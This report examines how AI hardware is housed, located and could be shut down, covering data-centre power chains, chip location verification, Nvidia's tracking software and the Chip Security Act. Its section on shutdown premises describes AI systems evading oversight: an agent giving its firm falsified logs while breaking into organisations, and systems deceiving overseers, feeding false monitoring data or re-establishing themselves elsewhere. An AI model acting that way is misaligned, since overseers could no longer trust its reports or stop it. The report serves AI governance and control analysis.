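# Physical Location and Access to AI Hardware: Oversight, Inspection and Shutdown

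## How AI hardware is housed, and why its location might matter for control

Physical control over AI hardware means the ability to find, examine or switch off the machines on which an artificial intelligence (AI) system runs. A trained AI model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy, but the processors that run it are expensive, draw large amounts of electricity, and stand in buildings with addresses, owners and locked doors. Researchers who study AI regulation have asked whether governments and companies could use these facts to monitor AI systems and, in an emergency, to stop one. By the summer of 2026 the question had reached politics. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) recounted how AI agents had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Representative Ted Lieu had also co-introduced an AI Kill Switch Act,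 which *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026) opposed.

### From chip to building

The basic unit of AI hardware is the AI chip, a processor built for training or running AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), though Google makes its own kind, called TPUs. A server contains a few of these chips, along with ordinary processors and memory. Servers are mounted in racks, which are tall metal cabinets, and rows of racks fill a hall. A data centre is one or more buildings that house these halls and their power, cooling and network equipment.

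According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a common rack, NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, is a little over two metres tall, takes up about half a square metre of floor, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts. Racks in data centres that do no AI work commonly draw about 10 kilowatts. Fans cannot remove that much heat from so small a space, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and transfers the heat to water, and large machines outside the building release the heat into the air.

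A data centre also needs two kinds of network, one linking the chips inside the building to each other and one linking the building to the internet. Users and most engineers work with the machines remotely, through the internet connection. Distance adds little delay. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model takes on the order of ten seconds to write a thousand words. A company can therefore serve customers in one country from a building in another, where different laws apply.

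Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *EasyRider*, trace electricity from the utility's connection, at about 13,800 volts, to the processor, which runs at roughly one volt. An on-site substation steps the voltage down and feeds the switchgear, the heavy breakers that route and disconnect circuits. The current then passes through uninterruptible power supplies, which hold enough energy to bridge a short failure. Power distribution units divide it among rows of racks, and branch circuits carry it to each rack. *Scalable Reference Electrical Architectures for Modern Data Centers* (2026) also includes standby generators, the switches that change over to them, and large batteries. Somebody could interrupt the supply at any stage, and the stage determines how much equipment loses power. Opening a branch circuit may stop a single rack, while cutting the utility's line affects the whole site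 unless backup power takes over.

### Who controls what

Different firms often hold different parts of this chain. Five roles matter, though one company may fill several of them.

| Party | What it controls | What it often lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (made the model) | The original model weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model; the software, where it runs the model itself | The building; any copy that another firm runs |
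| Deployer (puts the model to use) | The system's instructions, tools and accounts | The building, and often the servers |
| Cloud provider (rents out computing power) | Servers, customer accounts, billing and usage records | A view of its customers' code and data |
| Building operator | Doors, cooling, and power inside the site | Logins to its tenants' servers |
| Utility | The grid connection | Information about the computing; command of on-site power |

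*From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the world's data centres consumed 416 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024. Hyperscale sites, the very large ones that companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft run, used 166, and companies' own data centres used 106. Colocation and service providers used the remaining 144, about a third. In colocation, a tenant keeps its own or leased servers in a building that someone else runs. These figures cover all computing, so they don't show the exact share for AI, but they suggest that this separation of building and server is not unusual.

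Even a flagship site can involve several companies. For the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI's data-centre directory lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user, with 824 megawatts of power for computing equipment. According to the industry directory Baxtel, Crusoe built the eight buildings and leases them to Oracle, and AEP Texas is the utility. The property news outlet Bisnow reported that Crusoe secured the land through a ground lease with Lancium, which provides the power infrastructure. An official who wanted to stop a model at Abilene might have to deal with all five companies, and would first have to work out what each could do.

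Suppose a firm rents one rack in a colocation building. The night manager has the key to the room and can switch the rack off, but he has no password and cannot find out what the servers are doing. The firm's engineer, in another city, can log in and delete the model, but if the network fails, she can do nothing until somebody lets her into the room.

Both halves of the example have real counterparts. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, states in its technical documentation that no person or system can log in to the host machines of its Nitro System, the platform under its rented servers, or read a customer's memory there. Staff maintain the machines through a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data. AWS is describing its own product, but if the description is accurate, it has physical control of machines whose contents its staff cannot read. *More details about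 the Oct. 4 Facebook outage* (Facebook, 2021) describes the reverse case, in which a network failure cut the company's engineers off from its data centres. The company had to send people to the sites, where strict security delayed their entry and the equipment was designed to be difficult to modify even with physical access.

A person with only physical access can stop a machine but learn little from it. Someone with only a password can examine it remotely and shut it down in an orderly way, as long as the network and login keep working.

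### Training and serving

Training produces a model, and serving runs the finished model for users. Both may use the same hardware, but they place very different demands on a site.

In training, a very large number of chips work on one calculation. Each chip computes a set of corrections to the model's weights, then all the chips pause to exchange results before repeating the cycle, typically every few seconds. Jensen and colleagues describe clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs working in near lockstep. A job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while the chips compute and 7 while they communicate. At 72 to a rack, those GPUs would fill nearly 700 racks. Because the chips exchange data so often, they need fast links and, in practice, must be close together. Heim, Fist and colleagues wrote in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that training large systems required chips in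 one physical place. Epoch AI later treated this as only a likely norm for the next two years, since a developer could spread a run over several sites to use spare power, though this would add points of failure.

Serving has no such need. Each request goes to one running copy of the model, which needs only enough chips to hold the weights and compute an answer at a tolerable speed. Other copies work independently and can run in other buildings. This matters for control because, as Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, the sites that could run a system are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have produced it.

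Answering requests to a popular chatbot takes a great deal of hardware, much of it in the same giant data centers used for training. But use on many smaller machines can also add up. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, points out that once a developer releases a model's weights to the public, many individuals can download the model and run it on their own machines. A regulator who watched only the largest campuses would see nearly all frontier training but could miss an unknown share of the computing used to run models after training.

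### Six premises

The case for controlling AI through its hardware starts with how chips differ from files. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* calls computing hardware a rivalrous good, meaning that one party's use of a chip excludes another's, and says that people can identify, count and track it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, lists five properties that support using hardware for control: advanced AI requires computing power, large clusters are detectable, their owners can exclude others from them, their capacity is measurable, and a few companies dominate the supply.

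These properties make control plausible. To get from them to the claim that people could stop a particular AI system by acting on its hardware takes six premises:

1. The system runs on hardware that stands somewhere.
2. People can find that hardware.
3. Someone can reach it, both lawfully and in practice.
4. Acting on it stops the system, because no copy runs elsewhere.
5. All of this can happen in time.
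6. The cost is acceptable.

The first premise is close to a truism, but it supports less than it seems to, because "somewhere" may mean many places at once. Axios points out that strong AI systems run across many machines, so unplugging one would not stop them. This makes the second and fourth premises harder to defend, since anyone who wants to stop such a system has to find enough of the machines and act on them together.

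The fifth compares the time people need to notice a problem, agree on a response and get to the equipment with the time the system needs to do the harm or start up somewhere else. Colgan and colleagues concede that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an AI agent can re-establish itself faster than people can detect it and issue an order. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a system's power could grow quickly and that people may notice the growth too late, in which case faster off-switches for servers and data centres would help only a little.

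As for cost, the people best placed to shut the hardware down may be the ones who would lose most by doing so. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that companies are reluctant to turn off sources of revenue and that AI developers have so far found reasons to dismiss the warning signs they saw. The page comes from committed critics of the industry, and a court order could in principle override a company's reluctance. That would still take time, so the fifth premise applies again.

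All six conditions have to hold at once. If each had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, all six would hold only about 53% of the time. This calculation is only an illustration, and a system that worked against the people controlling it could invalidate both assumptions by making each condition less likely to hold and making the failures correlated. Colgan and colleagues note that a capable system could deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, or feed them false monitoring data, so that several safeguards fail together for the same reason.

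### Three cases

Which premise is weakest depends on the kind of site. A large training campus is easy to find, since Epoch AI observes that its cooling equipment is visible in satellite images, and it is run by a known company. During training, the fourth premise is also fairly strong, because the run depends on thousands of chips working in step, and anyone who had saved a copy of the half-trained model would need a comparable site to continue. The weakest premise is the one about cost. Epoch AI puts the cost of the Abilene campus at $31.2 billion, and few officials would idle such a site on a suspicion. Once the model is finished, the fourth premise weakens as well, because the model's weights can be sent elsewhere over a network.

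Switching off a single rented rack causes little disruption, but the rack is hard to find because it is one cabinet among many in an ordinary commercial building. Getting access to it also requires establishing what each party is allowed to do. Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case built from fairly ordinary business arrangements. A mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation data centre. The resulting agent breaks into several hundred organisations while giving the firm falsified logs. The model developer's licence governs what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or the hardware.

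The fourth premise fails if the model has been copied, because closing one site leaves the other copies running. The second and third premises must then hold for every copy, perhaps in several countries. Controlling the hardware can still reduce the number of copies or slow them down, but this is a more modest aim than stopping the system.

### Knowing, checking and stopping

Discussions of physical control over AI hardware often treat three different uses of it as one. Heim and colleagues nearly separate them when they describe cloud providers as possible record keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

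Oversight means knowing what hardware exists, where it is and who uses it, and it depends mainly on the first two premises. It does not require entering a building, and much of the information already exists in billing and usage records. But Epoch AI acknowledges that outsiders often do not know for sure who uses the computing power in a finished data centre, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can rent capacity in another jurisdiction, which defeats checks that rely on tracing chip shipments.

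Inspection means checking a particular claim, for instance that a given hall is used to serve a model and not to train one. It requires access, the third premise. It also requires that the equipment or its records hold evidence relevant to the claim, which none of the six premises covers. Heim and colleagues think a cloud provider can probably distinguish training from serving and measure how much computing a customer has used. It cannot establish what data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a required safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. The fourth premise hardly matters here, because a second copy in another city does not falsify what an inspector found in this one, though it limits how widely the finding applies. Inspection is also usually less urgent.

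Shutdown is the only use that needs all six premises. However, the person cutting the power does not need to understand the workload, so a utility can disconnect a customer without knowing what that customer computes. A law that makes companies register their data centres would help with oversight but would give nobody the right to enter them. A power to cut electricity would be of little use to an official who had no register and did not know which building to disconnect.

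## Location: knowing where the chips are

A useful register of AI hardware would list each chip and the building that houses it. Much of the work on keeping such a list accurate comes from export control. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and officials want to know whether chips sold to buyers in other countries have stayed there. But an accurate entry for a chip would not fully locate an AI system, because a system has more than one location.

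### Four locations

The chip is in one place, while copies of the model weights may be in several. The person giving the system its orders can be somewhere else, and so can the effects of what the system does.

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents a group of GPUs to a firm whose engineers log in from offices in another country. They store the master copy of their model's weights in a third country and load a copy into the GPUs' memory to run it. The model then answers requests from a fourth country or breaks into computers there.

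Several governments could claim authority over the model at once. Malaysian officials could have the GPUs switched off, but the firm could load the master copy onto rented chips elsewhere. A one-terabyte file takes about thirteen minutes to cross a ten-gigabit link, while moving the GPUs requires trucks and customs paperwork. The authorities where the engineers work could order them to stop the model, but that would help only if the engineers still controlled it. The people harmed might be the first to notice the problem, but their government would have neither the chips nor the engineers in its territory.

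Export control has the same problem. A GPU can be exactly where its export licence requires while a Chinese company rents it to train a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes remote access through the cloud as one of the easiest ways around the limits on shipping chips. American regulators have begun to respond. On 17 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced restrictions on shipments to Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, as reported in The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. According to eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations*, the new rules require a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that serves countries barred from buying them. To enforce this, regulators need the provider's customer records,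 because a chip's location doesn't show where the data centre's customers are.

Location verification, which means checking that a chip is where its owner says it is, therefore deals with only one of the four locations.

### Timing a reply

Phones find their position by GPS, but AI chips can't safely rely on it. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, gives two reasons. Satellite signals may not reach equipment inside a data centre, and a forger can imitate them for about $200. The paper prefers a method based on delay, which is much less precise but harder to fool. It works as follows:

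1. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known position, sends the chip a challenge: a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature. A valid one means that the reply came from something holding that chip's key. Because the number was new, nobody can have recorded the reply in advance.
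4. The server measures how long the exchange took, known as the round-trip time.
5. It converts half of that time into the greatest distance the signal could have covered in one direction.
6. Other landmark servers do the same, and the chip must lie where all the resulting circles overlap.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 2.5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. The limit in kilometres is 100 times the round trip in milliseconds. *AI Compute Governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong with a do-it-yourself version of the test, multiplies the whole round trip by 200 without halving it first, so its distance limits are twice as large as they need to be.

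A landmark server in Singapore could be used to check the location of a chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away. If the chip replied within 5 milliseconds, it could be in Malaysia, Singapore or parts of Indonesia, but not in mainland China. That is enough for an official who only needs to know that the chip has not gone to China. If the reply took 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 kilometres of the server, an area that includes Shenzhen. It might still be in Kuala Lumpur, but the test could no longer rule out China.

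A chip that replies quickly must be near, because no signal travels faster than light. But a nearby chip can also reply slowly, because many things can delay a signal. Internet traffic seldom takes the shortest path. IAPS gives the example of a message that travelled 11,050 kilometres from Moscow to New York, by way of Stockholm and Munich, although the direct distance is about 7,500 kilometres. The LessWrong exercise timed signals from one spot in British Columbia to two cloud providers. One provider took several times as long to reply as the other, and the distance calculated for it stretched across the Pacific, though some of that is because the calculation did not halve the round trip.

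The method therefore suits owners who want to show that they have obeyed the rules. It is little help in finding a hidden chip, which need not respond at all. For this reason, IAPS distinguishes between locating any chip, a problem it considers unsolved, and confirming that a chip is not in a forbidden country, which it thinks software could address soon. Still, if a chip has responded every week for a year and then stops, an investigator has a reason to ask why.

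The main practical problem is that chips often fail the test even when their owners have reported their location truthfully. A cautious regulator might assume that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, to allow for the fastest possible radio or satellite link. A 5-millisecond reply then shows only that the chip is within 750 kilometres of the landmark, and a chip must reply faster to prove it is within a given distance than it would if the regulator assumed a slower signal. IAPS tried this with real network timings and found that chips fairly close to a landmark would often reply too slowly, perhaps in more than half of cases. It calls these results false negatives because the test fails to confirm a true claim, but for an official looking for smuggled chips they would be false positives because they cast suspicion on innocent owners.

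If half of 100,000 properly located chips failed the location test, officials would have 50,000 unexplained results, far too many to investigate one at a time. But chips in one building share a network route, so they would tend to fail together, and one new landmark server nearby might allow thousands of them to pass. IAPS also suggests calibrating the test by having landmark servers measure the delays between one another. Its estimate of the failure rate rests on a moderate amount of experimentation, so the rate in a real system could be quite different.

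An owner could also cheat deliberately. An unusually direct private line can make a chip seem somewhat nearer than it is if the regulator has assumed ordinary internet delays. A stolen key is worse, because another machine near the landmark server could then answer for a chip that has left the country. IAPS expects the method to deter most owners, but not to withstand a determined, technically advanced opponent.

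### Recognising a chip without a key

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes a way to identify a chip without relying on a stored key. Manufacturing leaves small physical differences between GPUs of the same model, and a program that brings out these differences can produce a fingerprint for each chip.

The program fingerprints a GPU using a race between the chip's many parallel processing units. In each round, one thread (a single sequence of instructions) in each unit tries to read a shared counter and add one to it. The number a thread reads depends on how many others got there first, and the order varies from chip to chip. The program runs many rounds and joins the results into one long list of numbers, which serves as the fingerprint.

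If each chip had only one fingerprint, an owner could record it, move the chip and replay the recording. Tee and Happel therefore start the program with a number, called a seed, that determines which threads compete and how long each waits first. Different seeds give different fingerprints. Before selling a chip, the maker would run the program with many seeds and store the fingerprints. Later, a landmark server would send the chip an unused seed, compare the returned fingerprint with the stored one, and time the reply.

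They tested the program on 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs through a cloud provider. Each GPU ran it ten times with each of two seeds, which made 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each GPU and seed, eight runs served as the stored record and two as the later check. Matching a single later run to the most similar stored run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval: 97.3% to 99.5%). Taking the better match of two runs identified it every time (98.5% to 100%). In a further test of eight GPUs with 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

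This is a good result for recognising chips, but 24 chips is a small sample, and finding the right chip among thousands is harder. Tee and Happel also say that someone would need to check whether a fingerprint survives shipping, restarts, ageing and changes in temperature. If a chip answered one new seed a week for five years, the maker would have to register 260 seeds before selling it. At eight runs per seed, that would take about 100 minutes per chip.

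Timing is probably the hardest part. One millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to 100 kilometres, and the fingerprint takes 2,900 milliseconds to compute. If the running time varied by 1%, the uncertainty would be 29 milliseconds, or 2,900 kilometres. An owner who found a way to run the program faster could also move the chip farther away without increasing the total response time. Tee and Happel acknowledge both dangers, but their experiments measured how well the program identifies chips, not how steady its timing is. A regulator could not solve the problem by using the fingerprint for identity and a quick signed reply for distance, because a stolen key might answer from one place while the chip produced its fingerprint in another.

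### Signals, visits and sworn statements

Besides using signals, regulators can check where chips are by sending someone to look, asking for a video tour, or requiring the owner to swear to their location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) compares visits, video and signals. Visits are effective but need a lot of labour, so Avellar would keep them for high-risk exports. Video costs less but is easier to stage, and an owner might now use AI to fabricate the footage. Signals are fairly cheap and give almost continuous information, but they reveal little while a chip is in transit or in a warehouse, and smuggling often takes place on the way. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that smuggled chips typically arrive legally at a shell company or distributor in a third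 country, which relabels them and ships them to China.

| Method | Cost | Site with no outside network connection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed signal | Low for each check once landmark servers exist | Does not work | Blind during shipping and storage; honest chips may fail |
| Site visit | High | Works | Covers only the time of the visit |
| Video tour | Moderate | Works if the owner allows a camera and a temporary connection | The owner can stage or fabricate it |
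| Sworn declaration | Very low | Works | Only as good as the signer's honesty and knowledge |

Some data centres keep their machines off outside networks for security (an "air gap"), so signals cannot reach the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports chip tracking, recommends periodic visits instead. An executive could also sign a sworn declaration of where the chips are, which prosecutors could use if it proved false. But the declaration adds no independent evidence, and the executive may sign in good faith without knowing that a local partner has moved the chips.

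In September 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a comparison of the costs and benefits of ways to locate chips. It judged signals and physical inspections to be the two best methods, with signals the more cost-effective, and concluded that the best arrangement would probably combine a signal system with a small number of inspections. Avellar similarly suggests using signals as the first check, followed by a visit or video tour when a result looks odd. However, the number of visits stays small only if most chips with honest owners pass the signal test, so the failure rate that IAPS found directly affects cost. Some visits would also need to be random, because otherwise an owner who had learned to pass the signal test could expect never to be inspected.

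Cost estimates vary. IAPS put a simple software system at under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Much of the difference may depend on whether the landmarks have to be new, since one demonstration on Nvidia H100 chips used servers from Google's cloud instead. Even the highest figure is small compared with the cost of a campus like the one in Abilene.

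### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, introduced its own tracking software in December 2025. Installation was optional at that stage. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, noted that the software could report where each GPU was operating but could not disable one. Jacobs judged it unlikely to hinder smugglers, who could choose not to install it. In May, a technical post by Nvidia (2026) presented the product, by then called Fleet Intelligence, as a tool for monitoring and optimising large groups of GPUs.

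It has since become a means of enforcement. Nvidia first required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, a status that gives them preferred access to chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Nvidia went further on 30 November 2026. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* reported that it would require some overseas cloud providers specialising in AI to use the software, so that they could show the Commerce Department which chips they had and where. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery.

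The software is an open-source program that the customer installs on its servers. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the program reads operating data without changing anything and sends the data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it also obtains cryptographic proof that the components are genuine. It works on the older Hopper generation, but without that proof. Hopper includes the H100, which vendors in Shenzhen were openly selling despite the export controls, according to reporting that Transformer cites.

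Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but one very large training cluster can contain that many. The figure also doesn't show how well the software would work against an owner who wanted to deceive it, and TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia did not explain exactly how audits would verify location. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the company had not disclosed any penalties for refusing to comply either. Owners with something to hide are the least likely to have their chips in the system, although Nvidia can now make it harder for them to buy more.

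### The Chip Security Act

A bill in Congress would turn tracking from company policy into a legal duty. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking or keeping count of advanced AI chips sent abroad. Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among the sponsors of a matching House bill. Chipmakers could choose the method. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, the method could be software, changes to the chip or its built-in code, or possibly site inspections, and companies would have to notify the department if a chip turned up somewhere other than the location in its licence application. Infobae, a Spanish-language news site drawing on reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, lists sworn company declarations as another option under the bill.

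The bill does not require a kill switch, a way to disable a chip remotely. If it passed, officials might learn that a chip had reached China and still be unable to turn it off. Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that he would propose a stricter law the following year, under which advanced chips would need a valid licence to operate. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), pointed out that an early draft of the bill did not specify what should happen if users sent false location signals.

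In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other industry groups wrote to Congress that the bill's tracking requirements were burdensome and called for a feasibility study first. In March 2026 the association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected again, calling the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. But Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had readily agreed in technical discussions that they could do what the bill asked, though they had never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so Foster is the only source for this claim.

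The broad claim that tracking is infeasible is hard to defend after Nvidia's announcement in November. Google also tracks its own AI chips across its data centres, two people with knowledge of its operations told Reuters in 2025. But Google is tracking its own chips, and Fleet Intelligence relies on customers to install a program. Neither example shows that tracking would work against an owner who has physical possession of the chip and a strong reason to cheat. The association may be right that nobody has tested tracking against such an owner, even if ordinary location reporting is now routine.

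The more important disagreement is whether tracking has to be secure against everyone. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that even an imperfect system would give investigators an early warning and raise the risk for smugglers. This seems right for companies that fear losing their supply of chips, but it is less persuasive for a government willing to spend heavily and unconcerned about discovery. Transformer reports the industry's other objection, that foreign customers may distrust chips that track their location and turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Better tracking would not necessarily meet that objection, since customers may object to being tracked at all.

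The bill would cost the government little. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that Congress would need to approve $12 million in spending from 2026 to 2031. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026. The journalist Maggie Eastland reported on 4 December that Senator Tim Scott, the last congressional leader whose consent was needed, had agreed the day before to attach it to the annual defence bill. The chip bill was not yet law then, because Congress still had to pass the defence bill. Eastland noted that Congress had passed one every year for half a century.

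### Megaspeed

The location of Nvidia chips bought by Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, is disputed. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, linked the company to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases, Tom's Hardware reported. American and Singaporean authorities have been investigating for more than a year whether some of the chips ended up in China, and Infobae describes the American investigation as criminal. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with export controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the GPUs. None of the reports, which date from late 2026, cites an official finding that Megaspeed diverted chips.

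The purchase records establish roughly what Megaspeed bought, but a sale to a Singapore company does not reveal where the equipment went afterwards. Huang's statement bears more directly on the question. If Nvidia's staff did find every GPU, then large-scale diversion before the count is unlikely. But Nvidia had an interest in the answer, and as reported the statement gives neither the dates of the visits nor any sign that somebody independent checked the serial numbers. (What an inspector has to do to make such a count reliable is a matter for the section on inspection.)

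Even a perfect count would go out of date. In April 2026, the landlord at a Malaysian data centre ended Megaspeed's contract and reassigned 68.4 megawatts of capacity. At the power density of current AI racks, that could supply somewhat fewer than 50,000 GPUs. Any chips Megaspeed kept there would have had to move, and neither an earlier count nor a timed signal would have shown where they were while they were in trucks or warehouses.

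The chips could also have stayed in Malaysia while customers in China used them over the internet. Counting the GPUs would not reveal this, but contracts, payments and login records might.

Nvidia told *MIT Technology Review* that the diversion found by authorities and the press was insignificant. C4ADS traced only $13.4 million worth of GPUs moving along regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025. But both findings cover only what someone detected, in a period when nobody routinely checked where exported chips were. Fleet Intelligence became compulsory for some overseas cloud providers only at the end of November 2026, and it cannot determine where a chip was in 2024.

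## Physical footprint: what power, cooling and construction show from outside

A timed signal or a sworn declaration is useful only if the owner of the chips cooperates. Outsiders can also estimate how much computing a site holds without the owner's help, using satellite images and construction documents such as permits. They look for the site's physical footprint, which includes power lines, cooling units, heat and building work. This works because nearly all the electricity a data centre uses leaves it as heat.

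### Electricity in, heat out

Nearly all the electricity a data hall uses becomes heat. Its processors compute by switching billions of transistors on and off, and each switch moves a little electric charge through material whose resistance turns the energy into heat. Fans and pumps create motion, but friction soon turns that into heat as well. The finished model stores almost none of the energy used to produce it. A hall that draws 100 megawatts must therefore remove very nearly 100 megawatts of heat for as long as it runs, or the equipment will overheat and shut down.

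A site's substation and power lines limit how much energy can enter, and its cooling units limit how much heat can leave. Both are expensive, so an operator has little reason to buy much more of either than the chips will need. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that his team often has little direct information about a site's power but can estimate it from cooling, and then estimate computing capacity and cost from power.

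Equipment counts measure a site's capacity. Epoch AI says that the sites in its directory typically use 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance.

### From fans to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers get from a photograph to a number of chips:

1. They find the site through news reports, company announcements, permits or older databases. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised the new buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana.
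2. They check that it is a data centre. A warehouse may be just as large, but it lacks the combination of outdoor cooling units, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation.
3. They identify the type of cooling equipment and count the units and the fans on each. The fans show up best in images where each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.
4. They estimate how much heat one unit can remove, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model relates capacity to the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it occupies.
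5. They calculate IT power, meaning the power available to the computing equipment: capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead. The overhead is there because the cooling also removes heat from power supplies and lighting.
6. They calculate the number of chips: IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead). The server overhead allows for the ordinary processors, memory and networking inside each AI server, and the IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, for computing equipment outside those servers.
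7. They compare the result with permits, utility statements and company filings.

Photographs of a finished building don't show which chips are inside, so the sixth step relies on other evidence. Epoch AI usually infers the chip type from its estimates of which companies own which chips, and assumes that a chip enters service about three months after its sale. Because chips differ in speed, it reports computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that would match the site's peak performance.

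The cooling model performed best on a Google data centre in Omaha. In an image of one building, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, which release heat by evaporating water. Each tower had two fans 5.5 metres across. The model calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from these details. A permit document gave the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which is about 212 megawatts by the industry's standard conversion.

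Epoch AI could compare its estimates of cooling capacity with the true figure in only two cases, and it calls both results near-perfect. In other cases, it compared the model's results with other reference figures, such as a known number of chips, and the results fell between 77% and 118% of those figures. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using these reference data, so the model may do worse on new sites. More broadly, Epoch AI estimates that its figures for IT power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. Larger errors are possible because, according to manufacturers' specifications, the same unit can have as little as half or as much as twice the predicted capacity, depending on how the operator runs it.

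### An estimate for Eagle Mountain

Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* covers a site in Utah that Meta owns and uses. It estimates 133 megawatts of IT power and 151,000 H100-equivalents, assuming the chips are Nvidia B300s. The cooling equipment consists of dry coolers, which blow outside air across pipes of warm liquid.

The 151,000 figure measures performance, and the number of physical chips is much smaller. Epoch AI counts 110,000 B300-generation chips at another site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, as equal to 278,000 H100s, or about 2.5 H100s per chip. Dividing 151,000 by 2.5 gives roughly 60,000 chips at Eagle Mountain. Each would use about 2.2 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and networking.

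Every step after counting the cooling units is a multiplication or division, so any percentage error in cooling capacity produces the same percentage error in the chip count.

| If the true cooling capacity is | IT power | H100-equivalents | B300 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 133 MW | 151,000 | 60,000 |
| Lower by a factor of 1.4 | 95 MW | 108,000 | 43,000 |
| Higher by a factor of 1.4 | 186 MW | 211,000 | 84,000 |
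| Half the estimate | 67 MW | 76,000 | 30,000 |
| Double the estimate | 266 MW | 302,000 | 120,000 |

A wrong guess about the type of chip would cause a different kind of error. If Meta had filled the halls with H100s, the same 133 megawatts would support 96,000 chips at about 1.4 kilowatts each. The count would be more than 50% higher than estimated, but computing capacity would be more than a third lower, because the older chips do less with each watt. An inspector who expected 60,000 chips and found 96,000 might wrongly suspect a secret expansion.

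The dates are also partly guesswork, because Epoch AI had only two high-resolution images of the site. An image from September 2025 showed coloured smears on a few of the cooling fans. Spinning blades leave these smears because a satellite records different colours at slightly different instants. Epoch AI took them as a sign of testing and assumed that the buildings would be operating 90 days later. It had no strong evidence that they were until an image from early May 2026 showed smears on many fans and cars parked at the entrances.

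### Errors of type, and unknown users

Misidentifying cooling equipment can cause a larger error than miscounting it. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, it got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. That led the researchers to notice that the units were air-cooled condensers, which have a much lower capacity for their size. A similar mistake would be harder to catch if the estimate were plausible.

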